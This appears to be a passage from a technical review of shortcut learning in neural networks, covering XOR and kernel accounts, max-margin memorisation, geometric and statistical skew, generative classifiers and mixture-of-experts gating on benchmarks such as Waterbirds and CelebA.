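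To test the account on photographs, Lim and colleagues estimated the kernel of a pretrained ResNet-18 from 500 training images. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the test did not show that the account could predict shortcuts in advance. In a cleaner test, they put a patch in the corner of handwritten digits and enlarged it from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels. The shortcut matched the top eigenfunctions better as the patch grew.

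### The XOR model, step by step

Kernel results rely on the approximation that the network is nearly linear in its parameters, which doesn't hold for real networks of moderate width. Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar avoid this simplification in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, where they analyze ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network on the logistic loss.

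Each input has d coordinates, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule), so neither coordinate predicts the label alone. The third coordinate is the spurious attribute, which agrees with the label with probability ρ, and the rest are noise. The causal feature therefore requires a product of two coordinates, while the shortcut is a single coordinate. The network has two layers, which train together, and its p hidden units start with small random weights. Every training step uses a fresh batch of examples.

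The proof follows two parts of each unit's weights, the part that helps with XOR (the signal) and the weight on the third coordinate (the shortcut). With θ for the size of the initial weights, training passes through three phases:

| Phase | Number of steps, up to a constant | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Each unit's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its output weight |
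| Ib | log log d / η | The shortcut weight grows exponentially and comes to dominate the unit |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The shortcut grows more slowly, and the signal barely grows at all |

The first phase matters because a unit can use the shortcut only if the two signs agree. For example, a unit that switches on for x₃ = +1 must add evidence for the label +1. If the signs start out opposed, training quickly flips the sign of the shortcut weight.

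In phase Ib, the shortcut weight and the output weight reinforce each other, so the shortcut grows exponentially. The push on the shortcut is proportional to ρ − ½, so a weaker correlation slows its growth. The signal also grows exponentially, but it starts much smaller. Because the signal is an XOR, it has no linear relation to the label and receives a push only from inputs where it determines whether the unit is on or off. Such inputs are rare when the weights are random, because the signal then contributes only about as much as any other coordinate. Its push is therefore smaller than the shortcut's by a factor of about √d, or ten with 100 coordinates.

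Two effects then suppress the signal in phase II. First, the gradient from confidently classified examples shrinks, as in gradient starvation. Second, once the shortcut weight is large, it alone determines whether the ReLU is active, and the signal's contribution to the gradient becomes exponentially small. Each hidden unit is then in effect a gate on the spurious attribute, although the network has no router.

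LaBonte and Muthukumar prove the final result for correlations so strong that the minority share, 1 − ρ, shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. They stop training after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. At that point, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups. The theorem does not cover further training, and it applies only to two-layer networks with binary inputs and a single shortcut.

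### When the correlation stays below one

If ρ is constant, the shortcut stops growing at the margin ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), the same balance point as in the starvation table. In simulations with 100 coordinates and a large enough minority share, the shortcut weights rose and then fell back, which allowed the network to learn the signal. Several units with small shortcut weights learned XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept the shortcut, so the network learned the signal without forgetting the attribute.

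LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long the signal takes to catch up by reducing the network to one idealised unit. Starting from the balance point, with γ for the margin there, the signal grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2ρ(1 − ρ)γ, where γ = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

It overtakes the shortcut when it reaches √γ. For a signal that starts at 0.01, the formula gives these times, in steps multiplied by the learning rate:

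| ρ | Growth rate R | Time until the signal overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 404 |

The delay hardly changes up to ρ = 0.9 and then rises steeply. *Complexity Matters* reports the same pattern in experiments, where training time hardly depended on the correlation up to a threshold and increased suddenly beyond it. The agreement is encouraging, but the formula describes a single unit, and the experiments used different functions.

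A network can start learning the core feature before it has finished learning the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues also trained networks on staircase functions, which a network can learn in steps from easy terms to harder ones, and found that the network learned parts of both features at the same time. This overlap matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly, treats its mistakes as likely minority examples and gives them more weight in a second round. If the first network has already learned some of the core feature, or has not yet fully learned the shortcut, the method gives more weight to the wrong examples.

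Depth may also change how examples that fit a shortcut interact with those that contradict it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) compares the gradients from these two groups. In one-layer models with an imbalance ratio of 0.7 or more, the gradients remained almost directly opposed, with a cosine similarity near −0.9. In two-layer models at a ratio of 0.9, the similarity rose to −0.04, so learning from one group no longer undid learning from the other. However, models could still fail to learn the general rule without this conflict. Two-layer models at a ratio of 0.5 ended with a similarity of 0.16, but those with two attention heads never learned the rule.

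### Which features win in language models?

In 2026, researchers measured a similar competition in fine-tuned language models. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to separate Spanish code from English prose, so language and type of text predicted the label equally well. When they then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language.

They repeated the test with 37 features in 663 pairs, each in both pairings of the feature values. They gave each feature a single *strength*, like a chess rating, and used the difference between two strengths to predict which feature the classifier would follow and how firmly. For pairs not used to calculate the strengths, they predicted the right feature in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations. Language and unusual spelling were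 among the strongest features, while whether a passage contained lies was among the weakest.

For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it moved the average activation. This fits the availability and kernel accounts, in which amplification sets the speed of learning. The relationship was weaker for fine-tuning, which can change the activations. Adding examples that contradicted the stronger feature shifted the classifier towards the weaker one. The size of this effect depended on the number of such examples rather than their share of the data, although the starvation table suggests that the share should matter.

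The measurements show which feature the model relies on at the end of training, but not which one it learned first. AI systems did most of the experimental work, and the lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions was wrong.

### What would tell the accounts apart?

The accounts overlap. A large background is more available and has a larger eigenvalue, and it starves the bird once the network has learned it. They still differ in which change to the experiment should matter:

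| Account | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Make the shortcut noisier but keep it linear | The network still relies on it, even at a cost to in-distribution accuracy |
| Gradient starvation | Keep the outputs small, with the same data | The causal feature gains influence |
| Availability | Enlarge the bird, with the same ρ | Reliance on the background falls |
| Kernel | Compute the eigenvalues before training | They give the order of learning, even for a linear network |
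| Compression | Add examples, with the same ρ | The network switches features at a predictable number |

Experiments support the first three results at least in part, but each of these experiments also has another possible explanation. For example, spectral decoupling changes the whole loss, not only the gradients from majority examples. Lim and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, even a very strong output penalty leads back to the squared-error solution, which can still follow the shortcut. Gradient starvation therefore cannot be the only cause. Most plausibly, a feature's availability and its correlation with the label determine how fast the network starts to learn it, and the shrinking gradient then increases the advantage of the feature learned faster.

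### A gate that learns beside its experts

None of these studies trained a mixture of experts, so what follows about gates is inference. The proofs about routers suggest that the experts would start learning before the gate, because a gate receives almost no gradient when its experts are nearly identical.

If the experts have access to the background, each may learn the shortcut itself. The mixture then classifies the majority groups confidently, and the factor 1/(1 + e^m) shrinks both the gate's gradient and the experts' gradients. The gate could therefore leave the images unsorted even though the mixture relies heavily on the background. In that case, counting how many images of each group go to each expert would not reveal the shortcut.

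*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves a related result for attention, the part of a transformer that selects which tokens to draw information from. The gradient that reaches the attention scores is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. If the layers above memorise the training data and cut the loss to a hundredth, the limit on this gradient falls to a tenth, other things being equal. A router is in a similar position because it also selects information for layers that may learn faster than it does.

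Suppose instead that the gate does sort by background early on. Each expert then faces its own class ratio, and the starvation formula gives a different slowdown for each. The Waterbirds counts lead to these figures, for experts that have so far learned only their class ratio:

| | Share of rarer class | Push towards the bird feature | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert for land backgrounds | 1.6% | 0.031 | 6% |
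| Expert for water backgrounds | 14.8% | 0.253 | 51% |

The expert for water should thus learn to recognise birds much earlier than the expert for land. An experimenter could check this by recording each expert's accuracy on its rarer class during training.

The land expert's shortage of waterbirds can also be described in terms of the kernel. Apart from effects through the gate and any shared layers, a training step on one image changes the output on another only if top-1 routing sends both to the same expert.

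A linear gate adds no nonlinear layers, so by itself it should have little bias toward available features beyond what the data justify. But a gate late in a deep network takes its input from many nonlinear layers, which may already have amplified the background. Moving the same gate to different depths, with ρ and the experts unchanged, would test whether the bias comes from the gate or from the layers before it.

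## Why does the shortcut survive long training?

The order of learning explains why a network learns the background first, but not why it still relies on the background after fitting every training image. The ResNet50 that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained on Waterbirds fitted every training image but misclassified 40% of new images in the worst group. It must have fitted some minority images by *memorisation*, using something that does not generalise to new images, such as details peculiar to a single photograph. The bird predicts the label perfectly and would have generalised. An explanation therefore has to show why training leads to a shortcut plus memorised exceptions rather than the causal feature alone, when both fit the training data perfectly.

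### Which perfect fit does training choose?

The logistic loss approaches zero as the margin m grows but never reaches it, so training continues to enlarge the weights even after the network classifies every training example correctly. The examples with the smallest margins then supply most of the gradient. For linear models, the direction of the weights converges to that of the *max-margin classifier*, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. Equivalently, this classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. *Position* notes that a similar result holds for homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c.

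A small calculation shows how this preference can favour a shortcut. Each input has three parts:

- a causal input equal to the label y
- a shortcut input equal to 3a
- noise of length 10 in a private direction, perpendicular to the noise of every other example.

The training set has 1,000 majority examples and 10 minority examples. A linear classifier has a weight u on the causal input, a weight v on the shortcut input, and weights on the private directions. The weight along one example's private direction changes only that example's score, so the classifier can use it to memorise the example.

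The two shared inputs give a majority example a margin of u + 3v and a minority example a margin of u − 3v. The private direction has to supply whatever is missing from 1. Because the noise has length 10, adding s to a margin takes a weight of s/10, which adds s²/100 to the squared length of the weights. The total to minimise is therefore

u² + v² + 10(1 − u − 3v)² + 0.1(1 − u + 3v)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

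11.1u + 29.7v = 10.1
29.7u + 91.9v = 29.7

The solution is u = 0.334 and v = 0.215. With these values, the shared inputs leave majority examples 0.02 short of the required margin and minority examples 1.31 short. Both shortfalls are positive, so every example needs its private direction, as the formula assumes.

A new example's noise points in a direction the classifier has never used, so only the shared inputs count. A new majority example has a margin of 0.334 + 0.646 = +0.98. A new minority example has a margin of 0.334 − 0.646 = −0.31, which is an error. Comparing this classifier with others that also fit all the training data shows why training chooses it:

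| Classifier | Weight on causal input | Weight on shortcut | Squared length of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal input only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Causal input and memorisation | 0.910 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Shortcut and memorisation | 0 | 0.323 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.215 | 0.33 |

The shortcut is three times as strong as the causal input, so the classifier can use it with a small weight v, and memorising ten exceptions adds little to the total being minimised. If the two groups are the same size, replacing v with −v does not change this total, so the total is smallest at v = 0, where the classifier ignores the shortcut.

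With 1,000 majority examples, the classifier labels new minority examples correctly once the training data contain at least 22 minority examples. Even with a million majority examples, 23 are enough. In this example, the outcome depends on whether there are enough exceptions to make memorising them hard. It also depends on the strength of the shortcut. If the shortcut input were a instead of 3a, a new minority example would have a margin of +0.17 even with only ten minority examples in training.

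### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, identified this mechanism by first ruling out easier explanations. They considered only tasks that satisfy five conditions:

- the causal features predict the label perfectly
- their distribution is the same in training and testing
- given the label, the shortcut is independent of them
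- the shortcut takes only two values in training
- the shortcut and the causal features occupy separate inputs.

The simplest such task has one causal input, y, and one shortcut input, so it has only four distinct points. The max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut here, however strong the correlation. It also ignores the shortcut in the worked example if the private noise is removed. The four-point task therefore cannot reproduce what happens with real images, although it seems to fully capture the case of cows and camels on the wrong backgrounds.

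The remaining part of the explanation is that real data become harder to separate as they accumulate. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, using many random nonlinear features, and found that more training examples required longer weight vectors. They saw the same with CIFAR-10 photographs. They do not explain this growth, but they suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

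Let r be the length of the causal weights needed to separate the minority alone, divided by the length needed to separate all the data. A small minority makes r small, and this gap is the *geometric skew*. For a shortcut input of ±1, the informal version of their theorem, which leaves out small correction terms, puts the shortcut weight w within these limits:

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6, and reversing the shortcut on an example lowers its margin from 1 to −0.2 or less. If r is 0.8, w is at most 0.25. The lower limit is uninformative once r exceeds 0.25. In the worked example, separating the minority without the shortcut requires weights of length 0.30 and separating everything requires 0.95, so r is 0.32.

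Experiments on deep networks agree with the geometric account but do not prove it. Nagarajan and colleagues drew a line on each CIFAR-10 photograph, with the line's colour correlated with the class. A ResNet lost at least 10 points of accuracy when that correlation changed. In another test, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green. The tint was unrelated to the animal, but accuracy on all-green test images still fell by at least 20 points. They trace the drop to a correlation, which a person would not notice, between the label and differences between the colour channels.

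### Statistical skew

Gradient descent may not reach the max-margin classifier in any reasonable time. In the four-point task, that classifier ignores the shortcut, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that training still gave the shortcut some weight, which shrank very slowly relative to the causal weight. They call this second source of failure *statistical skew*.

The four-point task is simple enough to solve exactly if the shortcut input is ±1 and the loss is e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. After training for time t (steps multiplied by the learning rate), the margins are

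ln(1 + 2ρt) for the majority and ln(1 + 2(1 − ρ)t) for the minority.

The causal weight is half the sum of these margins and the shortcut weight is half their difference. At ρ = 0.95 this gives:

| Training time t | Causal weight | Shortcut weight | Ratio of shortcut to causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

Training never removes the shortcut weight. The weight's relative size shrinks only logarithmically, so a hundred times more training reduces the ratio from 0.18 to 0.11. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same 1/ln t rate for every task that meets their five conditions and has no geometric skew. The rate is multiplied by a factor that rises with ρ and is zero at ρ = 0.5.

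This leftover weight does less damage than geometric skew in the four-point task because the minority margin is positive throughout. At t = 10,000, a misleading shortcut would have to be 5.7 times as strong as in training to change the prediction.

To isolate the effect of statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, so any extra reliance on the shortcut must come from the skew. Training on the skewed data instead of the balanced data made both a fully connected network (on digits) and a ResNet (on CIFAR-10) less robust to test-time changes in the shortcut's strength and its correlation with the label.

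For linear models on tasks that meet the five conditions, the two skews account for all failures. Outside those conditions, Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes and argue against looking for a single mechanism.

### Does a larger model memorise more?

Memorisation requires spare capacity, which suggests that small models should be safer than *over-parameterised* ones, meaning models larger than they need to be to fit all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by training models of different sizes with a reweighted loss that gives every group the same total influence. For CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet10, and for Waterbirds they fitted logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from a pre-trained network.

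| Data set | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Widest networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training is biased towards the solution that memorises the fewest examples. They prove that, in a linear model with many noise inputs, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group when the minority makes up at most one in 2,001 examples and the shortcut is much less noisy than the causal feature. Without the noise inputs, reweighted training can keep worst-group error below a quarter.

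Reweighting fails in large models because it changes how much each example counts but not which examples must have a margin of 1. In the worked example, it would leave the weights at 0.334 and 0.215. Discarding majority examples does change the solution. With ten examples from each group, the shortcut weight is zero and every new example has a margin of +0.17. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced 3.4% of the data and got a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model. The average errors were nearly the same.

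The result does not mean that larger models are generally worse on minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied width, depth, architecture and pre-training under ordinary ERM, and report that increasing model size never hurt worst-group performance. Larger pre-trained models consistently did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) prove that over-parameterisation always improves minority performance in a random-feature model where the two groups follow different rules. In Waterbirds, by contrast, one rule about birds fits both groups.

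These findings are compatible. A small model trained by ERM generalises poorly to the minority because the minority contributes little to the average loss, while a large one does so because it can memorise the minority examples. The effect of size is clearest when reweighting forces the small model to learn from the minority.

### Evidence of memorisation

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, prove that memorisation can determine whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. They analyse a linear model trained with a vanishingly small penalty on large weights, using data that contains a causal feature, an amplified shortcut and noise specific to each example. As the noise disappears, the trained classifier relies only on the causal feature and classifies new examples correctly. With enough noise dimensions and a strong enough shortcut, it fits all the training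 data but predicts the attribute a on every new example, even though the correlation between a and the label is the same in both cases.

They also propose a remedy based on the difference between fitting an example and predicting it when it is held out. Two networks train on separate halves of the data, and each predicts the labels of the other half. After calibration, these predictions shift the main network's outputs during training so that poorly predicted examples count for more. Without group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but by only 0.9 points on CivilComments.

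Memorisation in a trained network may depend on only a few units. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues switched off up to three channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, choosing those with the largest gradients. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points on the majority groups but by up to 12 points on the minority groups, while minority test accuracy stayed relatively stable. So the channels seem to have helped with particular training images more than with recognising birds. But the network had fitted only 48% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land, the two minority groups, so the experiment does not show what happens once a network fits all its training images. Percentages also exaggerate changes in groups this small, since 12% of the landbirds on water is 22 images.

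### Is the preference for large margins to blame?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that shortcut learning comes from the loss function, cross-entropy (the general name for the logistic loss). They object that Sagawa and colleagues' theory uses a noisy causal feature, so even the best possible classifier for the training distribution would rely partly on the shortcut. A perfect causal feature removes that reason to use the shortcut. Simplicity bias does not explain their result either, because both of their features are linear.

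In one experiment, each input has 300 coordinates: the label itself, a shortcut of ±10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes fitted all of them, with a loss of about one billionth. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was about 90% on majority examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and 30% on minority examples, where it doesn't.

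This model has fewer parameters than training examples, so the shortcut can survive without over-parameterisation in the usual sense. The model needs only enough capacity to memorise the minority examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the causal feature if the minority is small enough, the shortcut is strong enough, and the number of noise coordinates is large compared with the number of *minority* examples. In a variant of the worked example where only the ten minority examples have private noise, there are 12 inputs for 1,010 examples, but the weights hardly change (0.338 and 0.221) and a new minority example still gets a margin of −0.32.

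Puli and colleagues propose replacing the preference for large margins with one for *equal* margins. They prove that with fewer inputs than examples, a linear classifier in their model that gives every training example the same margin must use the causal feature alone. They then designed losses that stop rewarding a margin beyond some threshold, and grouped them with spectral decoupling, whose penalty on large outputs has a similar effect. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM and the range for the four losses:

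| Group labels for tuning | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ERM | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Yes | Margin-controlling losses | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
| No | ERM | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| No | Margin-controlling losses | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat ERM on every data set in both settings, which supports the argument. But each figure averages only two runs, and ERM's accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Puli and colleagues suggest that high learning rates and penalties also keep margins from growing.

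The equal-margin theorem does not cover these networks, which are over-parameterised. In the original worked example, the classifier follows the shortcut even though every training margin is exactly 1, because it made the margins equal by memorising. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins no longer single out one solution in such models. Large margins are not always harmful. Hill and colleagues cite a result that, under certain conditions, the max-margin classifier is also the best for the worst group, and the worked example shows the same when the groups are equal in size. The preference for large margins does harm when the minority group is small enough to memorise easily.

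### Do generative classifiers avoid the problem?

An ordinary classifier is *discriminative*, meaning it learns the probability of each label given the input. Once the background and some memorised details are enough to predict the training labels, its loss does not reward representing the bird. A *generative classifier* learns how probable each input is given each label, then picks the label under which the input is most probable. This requires it to model the whole image, including the bird as well as the background.

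Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two. For images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and for text they used a language model that reads the label first. They trained all the classifiers from scratch and tuned them without group labels. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group or on new domains:

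| Data set | Discriminative (ERM) | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images from later years) | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The training objective may not be the only cause of the image results. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, although a larger ResNet did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion models also worked on compressed images from a pre-trained encoder. When a simple encoder fitted only to Waterbirds replaced it, worst-group accuracy on that dataset fell to 61.7%, still far above ERM.

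A test on CivilComments is better controlled because the architecture and number of parameters were the same throughout. Training to predict the label from the text gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Training to predict both the text and the label gave 35.4%, so learning to model text did not help by itself. Training to predict the text *given* the label gave 61.4%, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. The choice of objective therefore affects worst-group accuracy. The experiment does not show that margins are the reason, since majority examples also keep contributing gradient under the generative objective, which would counter gradient starvation.

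Li and colleagues also compared linear versions of the two methods on artificial data with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the causal feature had little noise, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the causal feature four times as noisy, the generative method did worse both in and out of distribution. They conclude that generative classifiers favour whichever features vary least within a class, which may not be the causal ones.

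An earlier study, *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), found that generative models alone do not prevent shortcuts. It tested variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. On coloured digits, classifiers combined with an autoencoder or trained on its codes were 11% to 13% accurate when the colour correlation reversed, compared with 18% for an ordinary network. These hybrids still learned the label discriminatively, and colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did.

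Another test by Yang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the later results, because it used a generative classifier, which models images given the label. They put a blue patch on 90% of portraits of blond people and on no others. The generative classifier scored 93.5% when every blond person had the patch, 61.2% without patches, and 4.0% when only the non-blond people had it. An ordinary network scored 99.8%, 90.9% and 4.5% in the same three conditions.

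The later finding about consistent features suggests an explanation. The patch looks identical every time and never appears on a non-blond person in training, so a generative model should assign an extremely low probability to a non-blond person with a patch. Waterbirds backgrounds vary much more, and both kinds of bird appear on both kinds of background. Generative training can help when a shortcut varies in appearance and has some exceptions in the training data, but it gives little protection against a uniform shortcut without exceptions. Yang and colleagues' own method confines the shortcut to one part of the code and classifies from the rest, which raised accuracy on reversed patches to 87.2%.

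### What this implies for experts

Nobody has tested these explanations on a mixture of experts, but the worked example extends to one. Suppose a top-1 gate sorts the inputs by attribute, and each of two linear experts separately reaches the smallest-norm solution for its own share, 500 majority and 5 minority examples. Halving the group sizes in the calculation gives:

| Classifier | Weight on causal input | Weight on shortcut | Margin of a new minority example |
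|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.334 | 0.215 | −0.31 |
| Each expert | 0.232 | 0.245 | −0.50 |

Splitting the data leaves each expert only five exceptions to memorise, so training is less likely to make it use the causal feature. Each expert also has fewer examples to learn from. To classify new minority examples correctly, each would need 22 minority examples of its own, or 44 in total, whereas a single classifier needs 22. In Waterbirds, the expert for land backgrounds could memorise its 56 waterbirds and still fail on new ones.

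The result depends on whether the experts still receive the attribute. Within one expert, the shortcut input is constant, so it acts as a strong bias towards the common label. If only the gate received the attribute and each expert had just an ordinary bias input of 1, a new minority example would have a margin of +0.09 and be classified correctly. Classic experts receive the whole photograph, including the background, so they would not have this protection.

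## Can a different gate prevent the shortcut?

If a gate causes harm by following the background, changing the gate should change how often the mixture fails. Methods that change the gate can therefore be used to test whether its use of the background causes failures, and they are also possible remedies. Some override a trained gate at test time, and others give the gate different inputs or train it on a different signal.

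### Overriding the gate at test time

Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, train the gate as usual but ignore it when the data may have changed. The language network BERT encodes two sentences, and its final layer is a mixture of up to 15 experts with soft routing. Each expert gives every label a probability.

During training, a penalty pushes the gate to send different inputs to different experts. For each pair of inputs in a batch, it multiplies the two inputs' gate weights for each expert and adds up the products. This similarity is 1 if both inputs go entirely to the same expert and 0 if they share no expert. The penalty grows with the squares of the similarities but leaves out the eight highest for each input, so small groups can share an expert without being penalized. Load balancing doesn't have this effect, because a gate that gave all experts equal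 weight on every input would balance the load perfectly, yet every expert would learn from the same data.

The penalty does not specify which property the gate should sort by. Honda and colleagues expect the experts to specialise in different cues, including shortcuts, so that some experts still work when one cue fails.

At test time they replace the gate with one of two rules. *Uniform weighting* averages the experts' probabilities. *Argmin weighting* takes the lowest probability that any expert gives each label, then picks the label for which this minimum is highest. This is the safest choice if any set of gate weights might be the right one. In this invented example, the two rules disagree:

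| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average | **0.45** | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | **0.20** | 0 |

With two labels and two experts, the two rules always give the same prediction. In the earlier worked example, both cancel the experts' opposite biases, as adding their scores did, and the mixture reaches 84.1% accuracy in every group. If each expert's output were constant, the two outputs would cancel completely and the mixture could only guess at random. Overriding the gate can therefore help only if the experts have learned something besides the attribute.

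The experiments used three tasks with known shortcuts. In MNLI (the sentence-pair task MultiNLI) and QQP, which asks whether two questions are paraphrases, the shortcut is how many words the sentences share. In FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, the shortcut is certain phrases in the claim. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy on a test set built to break the shortcut, averaged over five runs:

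| Model | MNLI / HANS | QQP / PAWS | FEVER / Symmetric v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% / 55.2% | 91.5% / 36.7% | 86.7% / 58.5% |
| Mixture with its own gate | 84.4% / 59.4% | 91.4% / 34.9% | 87.0% / 58.9% |
| Mixture, uniform weighting | 83.0% / 63.6% | 89.1% / 47.0% | 87.6% / 62.2% |
| Mixture, argmin weighting | 81.0% / 67.2% | 83.8% / 55.7% | 85.3% / 61.8% |

The second row is a direct measurement of a mixture on shortcut data. Out of distribution, the mixture differed from BERT by no more than the variation between runs, so the learned gate neither protected the model nor made it clearly worse. But all the experts shared one encoder, so this result does not show how a mixture of complete networks would behave.

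Argmin weighting raised accuracy on all three shifted test sets. The largest gain was on PAWS, but accuracy there was still only 55.7%, little better than random guessing on a two-label task. In-distribution accuracy stayed above 80%, so the experts' predictions were not constant. The training penalty also helped, since argmin weighting without it reached only 60.7% on HANS.

The gate weights suggest that the gate had sorted inputs partly by shortcut. On HANS and PAWS, where nearly all sentence pairs share many words, one or a few experts received most of the weight. The penalty, which measures how similarly the gate treats different inputs, rose from 0.017 on ordinary MNLI data to 0.633 on HANS, and from 0.003 on QQP to 0.329 on PAWS. Measuring such a change requires no labels, and Honda and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to override the gate. However, they set no threshold,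 and the penalty fell on the shifted FEVER sets.

They also grouped FEVER claims by six phrases that correlate with a label. Different experts dominated for different phrases, although "united states" had no dominant expert. "Did not", "does not" and "to be" shared one. All three correlate with the label "refutes", so their shared expert may have specialised in the label rather than in a phrase.

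### Sharpening the gate

Overriding the gate discards whatever it has learned about which expert to trust. In *Diverse and Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Sun, Hassan and colleagues (2026) instead train the gate to choose more decisively. Their method, DiSCO, classifies graphs such as molecules, where the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Each expert selects part of the graph and predicts the label from it, and a penalty discourages the experts from selecting the same parts. The gate receives statistics about the experts' predictions, such as their confidence, and learns to favour the experts with the lowest loss on each training graph.

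A theorem limits the mixture's expected loss on new data to the sum of

- the loss of the best possible predictor for that data
- the extra loss of the most suitable expert
- the average of (1 − π)Γ, where π is the gate's weight on that expert and Γ is the largest amount by which another expert's loss exceeds that expert's.

If the gate gives the right expert a weight of 0.9 and Γ is 2, the third term is 0.2. If a misleading attribute cuts the weight to 0.1, the third term rises to 1.8. The theorem assumes that one expert is suitable for the new data but does not show that the gate will find that expert.

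Across six tests on the GOOD graph benchmark, the average score was 64.2 for ERM, 70.8 for the method with a single expert, and 75.3 with eight experts. (One of the data sets uses a ranking score instead of accuracy.) The single-expert version therefore achieved more than half of the improvement over ERM. The rest came from adding experts, which also increases computation. Removing the gate's training loss lowered the score on every test, by between 1.2 and 5.1 points. This suggests that the gate's training signal matters, but the tests do not isolate a gate that follows a spurious attribute.

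Another option is to leave the gate alone and train the experts to handle its mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* does this for language models and tests it by replacing each token's top-ranked experts with middle-ranked ones. The middle-ranked experts improved most. On 60,000 examples from unfamiliar benchmarks, the experts became more uniform in quality, but their average loss hardly changed.

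### Experts at different depths

*Partition-and-Debias* uses a gate that receives the experts' class predictions instead of the image. The gate is a single linear layer that turns these predictions into weights, in effect a search for consensus among the experts. The background can still influence the weights, but only through the experts' predictions.

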